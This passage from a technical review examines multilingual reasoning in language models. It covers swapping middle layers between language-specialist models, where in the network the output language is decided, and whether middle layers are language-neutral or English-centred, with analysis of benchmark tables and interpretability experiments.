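The swapped model is about as accurate on the French benchmarks as the English specialist, which was fine-tuned on English data and scores 74.27 while reasoning in English. The benefit of the swap is that the model's reasoning traces are in French, so a French speaker can read them. A French user who doesn't need French traces has little reason to use the swapped model.

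### Which problems the French model gets better at

The French average hides large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Native | Swapped | English-pivoted | Gain from swap | Original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 92.80 | 97.40 | 94.52 | +4.60 | 1.72 |
| Competition mathematics | 55.67 | 59.11 | 62.78 | +3.44 | 7.11 |
| Programming | 83.31 | 86.06 | 84.88 | +2.75 | 1.57 |
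| Science | 53.59 | 54.55 | 54.65 | +0.96 | 1.06 |
| General knowledge | 76.45 | 76.57 | 78.37 | +0.12 | 1.92 |

Grade-school mathematics accounts for 39 percent of the total gain, the largest share, although the native specialist trailed the pivoted model by only 1.7 points there. The swapped model scores 2.9 points above the pivoted one. On competition mathematics, which accounts for more than half of the original gap, the swap closes 48 percent of the gap.

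The 89 percent figure thus combines overshooting on easy problems with falling short on hard ones. If we don't count gains beyond the pivoted model's score, the swap closes 58 percent of the French gap. The pattern is similar in German and Spanish, where the swap closes 50 and 46 percent of the competition-mathematics gap. In Chinese and Swahili, it closes only about a quarter of that gap.

The swap closed the most of the gap on problems that the French specialist could nearly always solve already. The share of wrong answers on grade-school mathematics fell from 7.2 to 2.6 percent, a large relative improvement, but some of those wrong answers may not have been mistakes in reasoning. LightOn describes the French hybrid as "inheriting the stronger reasoning core of the English specialist". If the swap mainly transferred better reasoning, however, one might expect it to close more of the gap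 on the hardest problems.

A model can also fail by repeating itself endlessly or by not giving its final answer in the required form. Lasbordes and colleagues ran their tests at a high sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, because their models often looped at lower ones. Barua and colleagues classified a 70-billion-weight model's wrong answers to AIME problems. Repetition and formatting failures accounted for 11.3 percent of the errors in native reasoning but only 0.7 percent when the model reasoned in English. If the English middle layers only made the French specialist less likely to loop, its scores would rise even though its mathematics had not improved. Counting the loops and missing answers before and after the swap would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer of these failures.

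The Chinese results point to a similar problem. On grade-school mathematics, the Chinese native specialist scored 88.9 percent, the swapped model 88.2 and the pivoted model 94.8. The native specialist scored 96.0 percent on the same problems in English, even though it still reasoned in Chinese. Scores were lower only when both the questions and the reasoning traces were in Chinese, which suggests that the cause is not a lack of mathematical skill.

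This one benchmark accounts for much of the poor Chinese result. Without it, the swap closes 50 percent of the Chinese gap instead of 27 percent, which is more than in Swahili and not much less than in French and German. Lasbordes and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the distance between Chinese and English. The narrower window might also have reduced the gain, since the Chinese specialist received eight English layers instead of ten. Putting only layers 13 to 20 into the French specialist would show how much the last two layers contribute.

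### Middle layers from German and Chinese specialists

If the middle layers hold the same reasoning process in every language, it shouldn't matter much which specialist they come from. Lasbordes and colleagues tested this by putting layers 13 to 22 of the German and Chinese specialists into the French one.

| Source of layers 13 to 22 in the French model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| French (no swap) | 72.36 |
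| English | 74.74 |
| Chinese | 72.34 |
| German | 72.12 |

Neither the German nor the Chinese layers improved the French specialist, so the English layers must contribute something that the other two lack. This rules out the simple explanation that mixing any two specialists helps, perhaps because their random errors partly cancel.

The same result is good evidence that the layers are compatible. The middle layers of two specialists are, on average, nearly as far from each other as either is from the base model. Yet the French layers above the window could use the output of German or Chinese layers without further training. Scores on individual benchmarks stayed within 1.3 points of the unswapped model's. The swap didn't cause a breakdown, though given the noise, it might still have lowered the average score by up to about a point.

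The Swahili swap shows compatibility even more clearly. The English specialist scores 38.0 percent on the Swahili benchmarks. The swapped model, which takes layers 13 to 22 from the English specialist and everything else from the Swahili specialist, scores 69.1 percent. Most of what the English specialist lacked for working in Swahili must therefore be outside those ten layers. The ten layers work well in a Swahili model even though their fine-tuning included no Swahili, but they may have learned some during pretraining.

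The German and Chinese layers might work in the French specialist only because it hardly depends on what its middle layers learned in fine-tuning. Restoring layers 13 to 22 to their state in the base model would test this. If the French specialist still scored about 72 percent, the German and Chinese results would be weak evidence of a common reasoning process. If its accuracy fell sharply, those results would show that training in German or Chinese can replace what training in French had provided.

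Only the English layers help, which is harder to reconcile with a fully language-neutral process. All the specialists learned from versions of the same problems, so if the language of the traces made no difference to the middle layers, training in German or Chinese should have improved them as much as training in English did.

But the English specialist also had better data, because it learned from the original traces while the German and Chinese specialists learned from machine translations. The reasoning process could be the same in every language but better trained in the English specialist. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, since the Chinese specialist trained on about 479,000 and the English one on about 481,000.

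Lasbordes and colleagues instead suggest that the base model's middle layers already work with representations close to English, so English traces train them more effectively. In that case, the English layers would be better even if the translations were perfect. The source test can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict that only the English layers will help.

Training another English specialist on traces translated into German and back into English could separate the effect of language from that of data quality. Its traces would be in English but would contain at least as many translation errors as the German ones. If its middle layers improved the French model as much as the original English layers do, the English layers' advantage would come from the language. If they helped no more than the German layers, the advantage would come from data quality.

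The test supports something weaker than a fully language-neutral core, because layers from different specialists can be compatible without being equally good. The German and Chinese specialists average 72.6 and 70.8 percent in their own languages and are not clearly better reasoners than the French one, so there was little reason to expect their layers to improve it. The English specialist scores 77.0 percent in English, and its layers could be better versions of the same components without changing the test's result.

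### A smaller model and a test of cultural knowledge

Lasbordes and colleagues repeated the French experiment with SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights. The native specialist averaged 53.6 percent, the swapped model 55.0 and the pivoted model 55.5, so the swap closed about three quarters of the gap between the native and pivoted models. This appears to confirm the result in a second model family.

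Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from grade-school mathematics, where the score rose from 84.4 to 89.0 percent, compared with 82.8 for the pivoted model. Competition mathematics rose by 0.8 points out of a gap of 4.5, and science fell by 1.7 points. Without grade-school mathematics, the swap closed only 23 percent of the gap. The replication confirms the improvement on easy mathematics but gives little evidence that English middle layers transfer an ability to solve harder problems.

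Lasbordes and colleagues attribute the swapped model's high grade-school score to it keeping the base model's ability to do arithmetic in French. This explanation is odd because the gain came from adding English layers, and the native specialist had more French training but scored lower. It would make sense if French fine-tuning had damaged some of the base model's arithmetic in the middle layers and English fine-tuning had damaged less. Restoring the base model's middle layers would test this idea too.

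English layers might also bring in English assumptions, which mathematics tests would not reveal. The researchers therefore used Global-PIQA, a test of everyday common sense. More than 350 researchers wrote its questions in their native languages, and over half refer to local customs and culture.

| Language | Native | Swapped | English-pivoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 77.6 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| German | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
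| Spanish | 83.0 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 |
| Swahili | 80.8 | 83.1 | 81.5 |

The swapped models scored about 2 points higher than the native specialists in three of the five languages, but 0.7 points lower in French and 0.2 lower in Chinese. Lasbordes and colleagues write that the swapped models match or exceed the native specialists in all five languages, which is not strictly true for French and Chinese, though the differences are small. Given the gains in the other three languages, there is no sign that the swap did general damage to cultural knowledge.

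However, the test may not be sensitive enough to detect an English bias. The pivoted models write their whole traces in English and still score about as well as the native specialists, slightly better on average. If reasoning entirely in English doesn't lower the score, replacing ten layers is unlikely to. A bias might be easier to see in open-ended answers, such as what the model recommends to a user or assumes about a family or a workplace, than in multiple-choice answers.

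### Swaps that could still be tried

The most useful missing control is a swap between two French specialists. Taking layers 13 to 22 from a second French run with a different seed would show the effect of exchanging layers without changing the language. If this hybrid scored 73.4 percent, a point more than either French specialist, the German and Chinese layers would be about a point worse than French ones, even though they look equally good when compared with the unswapped model. If it scored 72.4 percent, using the German or Chinese layers instead of French ones would barely lower the score.

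Other informative swaps need only the published models. For example, the middle layers of the French English-pivoted specialist could be moved into the native French specialist. If they improved it as much as the English specialist's middle layers do, the benefit would come from the English traces, and the language of the questions and answers would not matter.

One could also put the French specialist's middle layers into the English specialist. On the English benchmarks, the English specialist scores 77.0 percent and the French one, still reasoning in French, scores 73.8. If the English specialist's advantage is located in layers 13 to 22, this swap should remove most of it. If accuracy stayed near 77 percent, that would mean the English specialist's outer layers can make up for weaker middle layers, and that the gain in the French model depends on how the middle and outer layers work together.

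## Where in the network is the output language decided?

The French specialist kept writing in French until the block of English layers extended past layer 22, so its upper layers seem to control the language of the trace. The Chinese specialist was less robust to the English layers. Other experiments suggest that the language is decided in the last two or three layers, in layers 6 to 8, or at no fixed depth.

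Some of this disagreement is about what "decided" means. A model has to recognise the language of the question, choose a language to write in, and find words in that language. These steps can happen at different points in the response or in different layers. An English-pivoted specialist, for example, chooses a language at least twice in one response, once for the trace and once for the answer. Recognition could be complete after a few layers even if the model finds its words only in the last few.

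The model's own text also helps to keep the language constant. Once a trace begins with a French sentence, every later token follows French text, so more French is the most likely continuation. This is presumably why Qi and colleagues could change the language of whole traces by supplying the first phrase. An intervention at any layer that affects only the first few words can therefore change thousands of later ones.

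### Retraining only the last layers

The argument that the last layers decide the output language starts from a model that answers questions correctly but in the wrong language. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on general-knowledge questions with all the instructions in Spanish. The model answered 76 percent correctly but wrote in Spanish only 0.3 percent of the time. With Japanese prompts, it wrote in Japanese about half the time.

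The logit lens was applied to each layer of a 64-layer model, and the resulting tokens were joined into words and run through a language identifier. English dominated up to layer 55, and the language of the question overtook it only after that. The hidden states for the same prompt in different languages were also very similar between layers 6 and 55, and became somewhat less similar afterwards.

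This is good evidence about where the model selects words, but weaker evidence about where the output language is decided. A hidden state in layer 30 could already encode "answer in French" in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode, and the late layers could then use it.

Tamo and colleagues also froze all but the last layers of the model and trained those on 2,000 examples about business subjects. The instructions were in English, but the question, reasoning and answer were in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. (The number of trained layers is given as two in the main text and three in an appendix. The reported 1.5 billion trained weights, under 5 percent of the model, are consistent with three.) The researchers then tested the model on other subjects. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of responses in the language of the question and the second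 is the task score.

| Test, with English instructions | Before training | Last layers trained | All layers trained | Random layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 / 61 | 99.6 / 74 | 99.9 / 79 | 98 / 2 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 7 / 57 | 99 / 85 | 95 / 87 | 54 / 0 |
| Reading comprehension | 11 / 53 | 100 / 54 | 100 / 52 | 98 / 1 |

Training only the last layers corrected the output language as well as training the whole model did. The gain in mathematics probably came more from format than from skill. Before training, the model solved only 66 percent of the problems even in English, which is low for a model of this size, and responses were limited to 512 tokens.

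The training also shows that the model recognizes the question's language before the retrained layers. Those layers learned to produce Hindi for Hindi questions and French for French ones, although the instructions were always in English. The hidden states that reach them must therefore still contain information about the question's language.

The random-layer control is meant to show that the choice of layers matters, but it is hard to interpret. Given French mathematics problems and French instructions, the control model wrote French 98 percent of the time but solved none of the problems. Training a few layers elsewhere should not do this much damage, since Bandarkar and Peng trained only the middle layers or only the outer layers of several models, and all of them still worked. Something else probably went wrong in the control runs, so they can't show that only the last layers can control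 the language.

Tamo and colleagues then repeated their measurements on the retrained model and found the middle layers almost unchanged. They present this as evidence that the intervention left the model's reasoning intact. But frozen layers below the trained ones must produce the same hidden states as before when they process the same text, so this result was almost guaranteed.

Retraining the last layers can also make a model less likely to answer in the language of the question. In Bloom-7.1B, an older multilingual model, training the last one to five layers on the same five languages reduced the share of English questions answered in English from 99 percent to between 35 and 88 percent, depending on the settings. The retrained layers had evidently learned in part to avoid English.

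### Training the first half of the network

If the choice were made only in the last layers, training the earlier ones should hardly affect it. *CoCo-CoLa* contains a direct test, using short factual questions without a reasoning trace. It measures how well a model keeps to the question's language by

ratio = correct answers in the question's language / (correct answers in that language + correct answers in English)

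counting only questions whose answers differ between the two languages. A model that gives 40 correct answers in French and 10 in English has a ratio of 80 percent, and one that gives 10 in French and 40 in English has a ratio of 20 percent, although both know the same number of answers.

Whether a small Llama model was fine-tuned on English or French questions affected the language of its answers much more than their accuracy. When tested on French questions, the version fine-tuned on English answered 53 percent correctly in either English or French, but only 13 percent of those correct answers were in French. The version fine-tuned on French answered 56 percent correctly, and 89 percent of those correct answers were in French.

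The researchers then trained the English-tuned models further in another language, updating only the earlier layers or only the later ones. The table gives the ratio in percent, averaged over French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The last column is for models that learned the task in that language from the start, with all layers updated.

| Model | English-tuned | Earlier layers retrained | Later layers retrained | Tuned in the language |
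|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 49 | 82 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 | 59 | 85 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 76 | 91 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15 | 78 | 92 | 92 |

Retraining the later layers worked better than retraining the earlier ones in every model, and the researchers conclude that the final layers determine the output language while the others have less effect. This conclusion fits the smallest model well, but in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, retraining only the earlier layers achieved about four fifths of the improvement. The frozen later layers of these models could already produce French or Hindi words, and did so when the hidden states reaching them changed in the right way.

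When the researchers retrained the later layers on all the languages together, just 200 examples per language brought the average ratio to between 78 and 87 percent. The models were therefore mostly learning when to use a language they could already write. The answers are only a few words long, though, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would stay in the language through thousands of tokens of reasoning.

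### An early switch in SmolLM3

The best-known claim that the output language is decided in the early layers comes from the first version of the *ReasonXL* paper (April 2026). Gurgurov and colleagues compared SmolLM3-3B before and after training it to reason in French. The weights changed most in the upper third of the network. The hidden states, measured at the last token of each prompt, changed sharply in layers 6 to 8 of 36, moved partway back toward the original ones in the middle layers, and diverged again near the output.

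Gurgurov and colleagues tested the early layers with activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one model into another while the second one runs. They ran the French-reasoning model on 150 problems and averaged its hidden states at the marker that opens the reasoning trace. They then inserted this average at the same place in the original model, one layer at a time. Inserting it in layers 6 to 8 made the original model write up to about 80 percent of its text in French, while inserting it in any other layer left French at about 1 percent. They called the early layers a "language-routing bottleneck".

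If this is right, the layers whose weights change most are not the ones that determine the output language. But the negative results in the upper layers are ambiguous. The original model's upper layers were never trained on hidden states from the French model, so they may have been unable to use a signal that the French model's own upper layers can use. The patch also changed only one token. If later tokens get the language information through attention in, say, layers 8 to 10, a change at layer 20 comes too late to affect them, even though layer 20 may still contribute to the language of each new word.

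The paper's October 2026 revision omits this analysis, which therefore deserves limited weight. The analysis also fits poorly with the layer swaps in Qwen3-8B, where the French specialist kept writing French after its early layers were replaced with English ones. The mismatch may be due to differences between the two models.

The revised version keeps the behavioural result that reinforcement learning recovers much of the accuracy lost in supervised training. According to the April version, in its own language each of the four finished models scored 0.7 to 5.1 points higher than the original SmolLM3 on an average of grade-school mathematics and reading comprehension, and in English 1.0 to 3.9 points lower. A model can therefore change its reasoning language and keep most of its ability, but this result doesn't depend on where in the network the change occurs.

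### Adding a direction to the hidden state

Steering changes the output language without training. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, collected hidden states for thousands of sentences and their translations, and looked for the directions in which the states varied most. From these he chose, for each layer, the direction d that best separated the two languages. During generation he changed the hidden state h at one layer to

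h′ = h + α Δ d

Here Δ is the average distance between the two languages along d, and α sets the strength of the shift. If English sentences average −4 along d and Chinese ones average +4, then Δ is 8. With α = 1, an average English state moves to +4, the Chinese average. With α = 3, it moves to +20, far beyond any normal Chinese sentence.

The method worked in seven models of 1 to 27 billion weights. In Qwen3.5-2B, adding the direction at layer 18 with α = 5 turned responses to English prompts into 99 percent Chinese characters, whereas a random change of the same size produced 3 percent. The best layers depended on the model, the pair of languages and even which of the two was the target. These are the results for the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-2B:

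| Change of language | Layers where steering worked best |
|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 17 to 23 |
| Chinese to English | a broad range |
| English to Spanish | 5 to 7 and 17 to 21 |
| Spanish to English | 12 to 17 |

This is strong evidence against a single "language layer". It is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, because many of the successful settings used an α of 2 to 5, which pushes the hidden state well outside its usual range. Steering from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20 succeeded completely with α = 1, so a shift of normal size was enough in that case.

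Srivastav also removed the direction by setting every hidden state's position along d to the average. For Chinese prompts, Qwen3.5-2B's output is normally 89 percent Chinese characters. Removing the direction in an early or middle layer hardly changed this share, but removing it at the last layer reduced it to 18 percent and gave mostly English. Srivastav suggests that the direction is part of a broader, possibly distributed representation, and does not conclude that it is necessary for language identity.

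Part of this pattern may arise because later layers can presumably recover the language after an early removal from the rest of the prompt, which is still in Chinese, while no layers remain to do so after a removal at the last layer. The average position is also halfway between Chinese and English rather than free of language, and the model apparently tends to produce English from there.

The experiments that included English all showed a preference for it. In Qwen3.5-9B, 83 percent of the steered responses counted as successful when the target was English, but only 7 percent when it was Chinese. The score may exaggerate this difference, since any text without Chinese characters counts as a move towards English. In some of the larger Qwen models, even random changes made Chinese responses drift into English. English therefore seems to be partly a default for these models when something disturbs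 the choice of language.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering in 32 languages, found that language-specific structure in Llama 3.1 8B was concentrated in layers 16 to 32, but steering worked at low strength in earlier layers and needed more strength in later ones. This may be partly because the norm of hidden states usually grows from layer to layer, so adding a vector of fixed norm changes later states proportionally less. An early change also passes through more layers that can amplify it.

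A single direction does not fully capture the choice of output language. On a score that combines being in the right language with being relevant, steering with the added direction averaged 85 across the 32 languages, while asking the model for the language averaged 68. For Swahili, however, steering scored about 50 and asking scored 80 or more, so the low steering score was not due to an inability to write Swahili.

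### How far the answers conflict

Most of these results fit a simple account in which the early layers encode the language of the prompt and any instruction about the answer. The hidden states then carry a signal favoring some output language to the late layers, which combine it with the content to produce words. Training the early layers can change this signal, adding a direction to the hidden states can change it on the way, and training the last layers can change how they use it. All three interventions would change the output, but none of them alone would show where the unmodified model determines the output language.

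The account also explains why *When Less Language is More* (2025) found that removing language components from hidden states harms the output language mainly in the upper layers, where little of the network remains to restore them. It explains the swap results too. The French specialist was trained only on French traces, so its upper layers could have learned to write French mostly regardless of the language preference reaching them. The output would then stay French when English layers are swapped in further down, but not when they are swapped into the upper part of the network.

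The narrow switch in SmolLM3 is the one result that fits badly, because a preference carried upwards should be possible to change at many depths, as it was in Srivastav's experiments. But Gurgurov and colleagues replaced one hidden state at the start of the trace, while Srivastav intervened at the last token of the prompt and every token the model generated. One could compare the two methods fairly by copying hidden states from the released French specialist into the English one at each layer, first at the opening token only and then at every token. If copying at the opening token changed the language only in a few early layers, but copying at every token changed it at many depths, both findings could be correct.

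### Can the language change without the accuracy?

Moving layers between specialists is useful only if a model's reasoning can improve without changing its output language. To test whether language and accuracy can vary separately, Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, trained models on the same reasoning in different languages. The questions were always in Korean, Chinese or German. For the answers, they took correct English solutions to about 7,200 grade-school problems and made three versions of each: the English original, a full translation into the question's language, and a mixed version that kept the English sentences but put names and objects from the problem in the question's language.

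They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base for each version and language. The table shows results on 125 problems of medium difficulty, averaged over two training runs. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of the trace in the question's language, both in percent.

| Language of the question | English traces | Translated traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 35.2 / 0.3 | 25.6 / 99.2 | 40.8 / 1.0 |
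| Chinese | 44.4 / 0.3 | 35.2 / 99.4 | 44.4 / 1.0 |
| German | 32.0 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 74.7 | 34.8 / 1.0 |

In German, the language of the trace changed almost completely, but accuracy did not change. The 74.7 percent figure probably understates how much German the model wrote, because the untrained model scored about the same and the measure has to classify single words. In Korean and Chinese, the models that wrote in the question's language scored 9 to 10 points lower than the ones that wrote in English. A second model, Gemma 3 4B, showed no clear differences in any language, but it solved so few of the medium problems that differences would have been hard to detect.

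Accuracy can also change while the language stays the same. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote about 98 percent of its traces for Korean questions in Korean and solved 65 percent of the easier problems. After fine-tuning on translated traces, it still wrote almost entirely in Korean but solved 83 percent of them.

The nearly identical scores do not rule out a small loss from reasoning in German. With 125 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so the average drop of 3.1 points that Lasbordes and colleagues measured for reasoning in German could easily go undetected here. The experiment does show that a complete change of language need not cause a large loss.

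Models trained on the mixed traces can learn from one language and write in another. They wrote 10 to 13 percent of their text in the question's language on easy problems, but only 1 to 2 percent on medium ones. On medium Korean problems, the mixed version of Qwen beat the translated version by 15 points while writing almost entirely in English.

Kwon and colleagues used the logit lens to see whether this shift was visible inside the Korean models. In the mixed model, the late layers gave some probability to Korean tokens on easy problems but very little on medium ones, while the middle layers showed no clear difference. This matches the late rise of the target language in *LinguaMap*, though here too the logit lens could have missed a preference for Korean that the middle layers stored in another form.

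## Are the middle layers independent of language or shaped by English?

Even if the late layers determine the words of a French trace, the earlier layers could represent the problem in a form that belongs to no language, or in one close to English or whichever language dominated pretraining. Every layer might also carry information about the language.

Each view has defenders. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe the middle layers as an abstract "concept space", though one that lies closer to English than to other languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, hold that models choose meanings in a space centred on English. In October 2026 the linguists Mikaela Martins and Jonathan Dunn challenged the idea of language-free middle layers in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual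 LLMs?*

Researchers disagree about which view the Llama study supports. Schut and colleagues cite it as evidence for a neutral space, while Lasbordes and colleagues cite it as evidence that models reason through representations close to English. The two views lead to different predictions. If the space is centred on English because English dominated pretraining, a model pretrained without English should be organised differently, and a concept taken from English text should steer a model better than the same concept taken from French. If the space is neutral, the source language shouldn't matter. The space could contain information about the language under either view.

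### Reading a hidden state as a word

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's hidden state as a token prediction, to prompts with one obvious next token. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then *fleur*, so the next token should be 花. The prompt contained no English, but the middle layers of Llama 2 decoded to "flower".

The pattern was the same in three sizes of the model and when the task was to fill in a missing Chinese word. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply and fell, and that of the Chinese word spiked in the last five layers. English made up almost 90 percent of Llama 2's pretraining text and Chinese 0.13 percent. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities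 of the Chinese and English words rose together, so English does not come first in every task.

The logit lens cannot show that a state is mainly English. Suppose a hidden state is (2, 1, 4) and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "flower" with the vector (2, 0, 0) and 花 with the vector (1, 1, 0). Their dot products with the state are 4 and 3, which softmax turns into 73 percent for "flower" and 27 percent for 花. The state's last entry affects neither score, although it accounts for 16 of the state's squared length of 21. That entry could represent the whole problem in a form unrelated to any word.

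Wendler and colleagues read their results in a similar way. They think Llama 2's concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, not that the model translates the prompt into English and starts again from there. They avoided a more refined tool, the tuned lens, because it is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer's state. It would have turned "flower" into 花 and hidden the effect they were looking for.

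Schut and colleagues applied the logit lens to whole sentences from four newer models and checked, for each word a model wrote, whether the English equivalent had appeared among the decoded tokens. In Chinese, where no word is spelled as in English, the equivalent appeared for 71 percent of the words from Gemma 2 27B, 69 percent from Mixtral 8x22B, 55 percent from Llama 3.1 70B and 41 percent from Aya 23 35B. Aya, trained on 23 languages, showed the least English. But Mixtral showed more than Llama even in French and German, which both models had learned, so the number of languages can't be the only factor.

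Most of the words that passed through English were nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, articles and prepositions seldom passed through English. A model that composed English sentences internally and then translated them would presumably also pass through "the" and "of", so the result fits better with a model whose concepts lie near English words.

### Steering with English concepts

Schut and colleagues also steered the models by adding vectors to their hidden states. They built a vector for a topic, such as animals, by subtracting the hidden states for unrelated sentences from those for sentences about the topic. They then added the vector while the model wrote in a given language, and counted a success if the output contained the target word and remained coherent. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in.

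This is better evidence for an English-centred space than the logit lens, because it measures an effect on the output. But English vectors might also work better because they are more accurate. If a model has learned the concept "animal" mostly from English text, ten English sentences may give a more accurate estimate of it than ten Dutch ones. Averaging the vectors from French, German, Dutch and Chinese would help separate these explanations, because errors specific to each language would partly cancel. If the average worked as well as the English vector, the concept itself could be language-neutral.

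### Models that never learned English

The most direct test is to change the pretraining data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20 to 90 percent of the text. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

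To examine the models, they used a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network that learns to imitate the feed-forward networks of the first, using units that are easier to interpret. At each layer it turns the hidden state into a long list of numbers called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Each feature can contribute to the imitated output of its own layer and of every later layer:

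features at layer L = ReLU(W × hidden state at layer L + b)

imitated output at layer M = sum over all layers L up to M of (D from L to M × features at layer L) + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices W and D and the constants b and c. It also penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, so a single feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as the idea of a season or the text being in German.

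Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly it responds to the five languages. If p is the share of a feature's active passages that are in a given language, then

multilingual score = −(sum of p × log p over the five languages) / log 5

A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one divided evenly between French and German scores log 2 / log 5, or 0.43. Average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model pretrained without English followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so a common space in the middle layers does not depend on English.

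English still has some influence on the shared space. As the share of English in pretraining rose, the overlap between the features for English and those for other languages grew from 77 to 84 percent. Most likely, any sufficiently deep model trained on several languages forms a shared space that lies closer to the languages that make up more of its training data.

These models have only about 178 million weights, and a model with four layers didn't show the pattern. The transcoder also imitates only the feed-forward networks, so the scores don't measure how attention treats different languages. A feature that responds to digits or full stops would get a high score without representing any concept. The pattern reappeared in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, though that is also a small model by current standards.

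### Similar progress towards an answer

Harrasse and colleagues studied the prediction of single words. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* studied mathematical reasoning in three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 32 billion weights. The study cut off reasoning traces in 11 languages at various points and made the model answer immediately. If the model was right before the answer had appeared in the trace, it had presumably worked the answer out in its hidden states. The study's score, between 0 and 1, averages the results over all the cut-off points and gives less weight to correct answers that were already visible in the trace.

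On grade-school problems, the largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in French, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems it scored at most 0.06 in any language, so this hidden progress is measurable only on easy mathematics. Memorization explains part of this progress. When the researchers changed a number in a question that the model had answered without a reasoning trace, it still gave the old answer about a third of the time.

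They then used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct answer from layer to layer. The curves were very similar in all the languages, which suggests that the same layers contribute to the answer whatever the language of the question. But the answers are numbers, and a number is the same token in English as in Swahili, so the curves can't show whether the space is language-neutral or English.

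The cosine similarities between hidden states are more informative on this question. States for well-resourced languages were closer to the English ones, even for Chinese and Russian, which don't use the Latin alphabet. States for Swahili, Telugu and Japanese were further away. The German states were nearly as close to the English ones when the model got the problem wrong as when it got it right, so the similarity doesn't come only from reaching the same answer. The Swahili states were further from the English ones in both cases and relatively closer to those of other languages. How close a language's states are to the English ones seems to depend on how well the model has learned that language.

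### Language information in all 16 layers

Martins and Dunn used Llama 3.2 1B, the model in which Harrasse and colleagues found mainly multilingual features in the middle layers. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens into one vector per layer. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for each language to get its centre, and recorded which centre each sentence was nearest to. If a layer were independent of language, translations of the same sentence should be about equally far from each centre.

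In practice, almost every sentence was nearest to the centre of its own language. The table gives the share in percent.

| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5 percent, for Spanish in layer 2. With transcripts of TED talks, no figure fell below 92 percent.

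In a second test, Martins and Dunn trained a simple classifier at each layer to recognise about 200 languages from the sentence vectors, using 5,000 sentences per language. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed sentences and false alarms, was 0.91 at the first layer and between 0.88 and 0.90 at all the others, and the middle layers did no worse than the last one. Random guessing would score about 0.005.

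Part of this information could be left over from the input. Because layers only add to the running vector, a middle state still contains traces of the original token's embedding. The average of these states over a Spanish sentence therefore partly reflects which tokens the sentence contained. That is enough to identify the language, even if the middle layers don't use this information.

Another experiment by Martins and Dunn avoids this objection. They collected 70 sentences that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana*, "This document will be published this week". They put a sentence clearly in one language before each of these and measured how far the states of the ambiguous sentence moved. Its own tokens stayed the same, so any movement had to come through attention. The states moved towards the language of the context, most strongly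 in the layers between the first and the last. So the model carries information about language from one sentence to the next, as well as retaining it from each token.

A Portuguese context moved the states further than a Spanish one, and Martins and Dunn conclude that the model treats ambiguous sentences as Spanish by default. This conclusion is less secure. In their published examples, the Portuguese context means something different from the Spanish one, so some of the extra movement could come from the content. The share of ambiguous sentences nearest to the Spanish centre was also inconsistent across layers, at 83 percent in layer 4, 23 percent in layer 8 and 99 percent in layer 11. In layer 15, every sentence in this set was nearest to the French centre, including those that were plainly Spanish or Portuguese. Centres computed from parliamentary speeches evidently reflect the kind of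 text as well as its language.

### Recoverable information need not be used

A layer can contain perfect information about language and still treat all languages alike. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a content part, which depends only on the meaning, and a constant offset for the language:

hidden state = content + language offset

Suppose two sentences have the contents (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and the offset is (0, 0, 3) for Spanish and (0, 0, −3) for Portuguese. The first sentence is then (1, 0, 3) in Spanish and (1, 0, −3) in Portuguese. Each language's centre equals its offset, and every sentence is nearest to its own language's centre. A classifier would therefore always identify the language correctly, even though the content of each sentence is the same in both languages.

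Whether the next layer uses the offset depends on its weights. For the first sentence, a neuron with the weights (2, 1, 0) computes 2 in either language, while one with the weights (2, 1, 1) computes 5 in Spanish and −1 in Portuguese. The middle layers could consist almost entirely of neurons that don't use the offset, while the late layers use it to choose the right words. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the features that control the output language in the last layers draw on information from the earliest ones. Martins and Dunn say that their results don't rule out language-agnostic content in the middle layers.

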